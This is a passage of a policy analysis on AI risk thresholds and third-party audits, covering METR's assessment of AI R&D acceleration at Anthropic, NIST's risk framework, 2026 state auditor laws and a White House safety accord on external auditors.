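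Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same evidence more firmly and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic stated on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a document stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress. But the difference matters because the policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold.

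The number still depended on judgements about which baseline to use, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and how to interpret evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as having "multiple plausible interpretations". But the number gave outsiders a definite claim to test, which the phrase "sufficiently minimized" does not. Anthropic made that claim harder to test by redacting most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

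Companies should therefore adopt thresholds that outsiders can check, as the institute argues, but Anthropic is right that existing tests can't provide a reliable one for biology. Tying a threshold to risk doesn't solve this, because nobody has the records needed to estimate, for example, whether the yearly chance that a company's model contributes to a pandemic is below one in a million.

A number works better as a trigger for outside review than as a final judgment, if the company also decides in advance how to treat uncertainty. METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 would already require a review if the rule is that the upper end must pass 2, but if the lower end must pass 2, the company could continue for some time without one. The upper end is the better choice where missing a danger would be far worse than holding an unnecessary review.

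### What current rules ask for

Emerging rules and commitments in the United States mostly require an assessment without specifying a method. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2023, is meant to help organisations consider trustworthiness when they design, use and evaluate AI. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Organisations may measure risks with quantitative, qualitative or mixed methods, and they set their own risk tolerance. A bank could follow the framework with a table of approval rates or with a year of interviews. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the framework is voluntary and NIST is updating it.

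State legislators are building on it, and three states passed laws about outside auditors in 2026:

| State | What the law does | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois (SB 315) | Requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access to the results and their publication | How auditors should weigh tests against documents and interviews |
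| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Has a state agency convene groups to write standards for auditors, creates a register, and bars unregistered auditors | The standards themselves |
| Virginia (HB 797) | Tells a commission to recommend how to license auditors | Whether to license them, and on what terms |

The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for such laws, compares the new auditors to accounting firms. But accountants have detailed standards for what to examine, and Krywko reported in September that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Chiodo adds that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. If a law guarantees access only to records, auditors could therefore miss the kind of information the bank's auditor learned from interviews.

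Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

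The accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence means. Desai warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the warning is sound. One company could commission a few automated tests and another a long investigation with interviews, and both could announce that they had an external auditor.

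Another difficulty is that the auditors are due a month before the standards. They could use that month to point out standards too vague to check, such as a promise of "adequate" monitoring. But if an auditor helps to write the standards, the company should hire a different one to judge whether its controls meet them.
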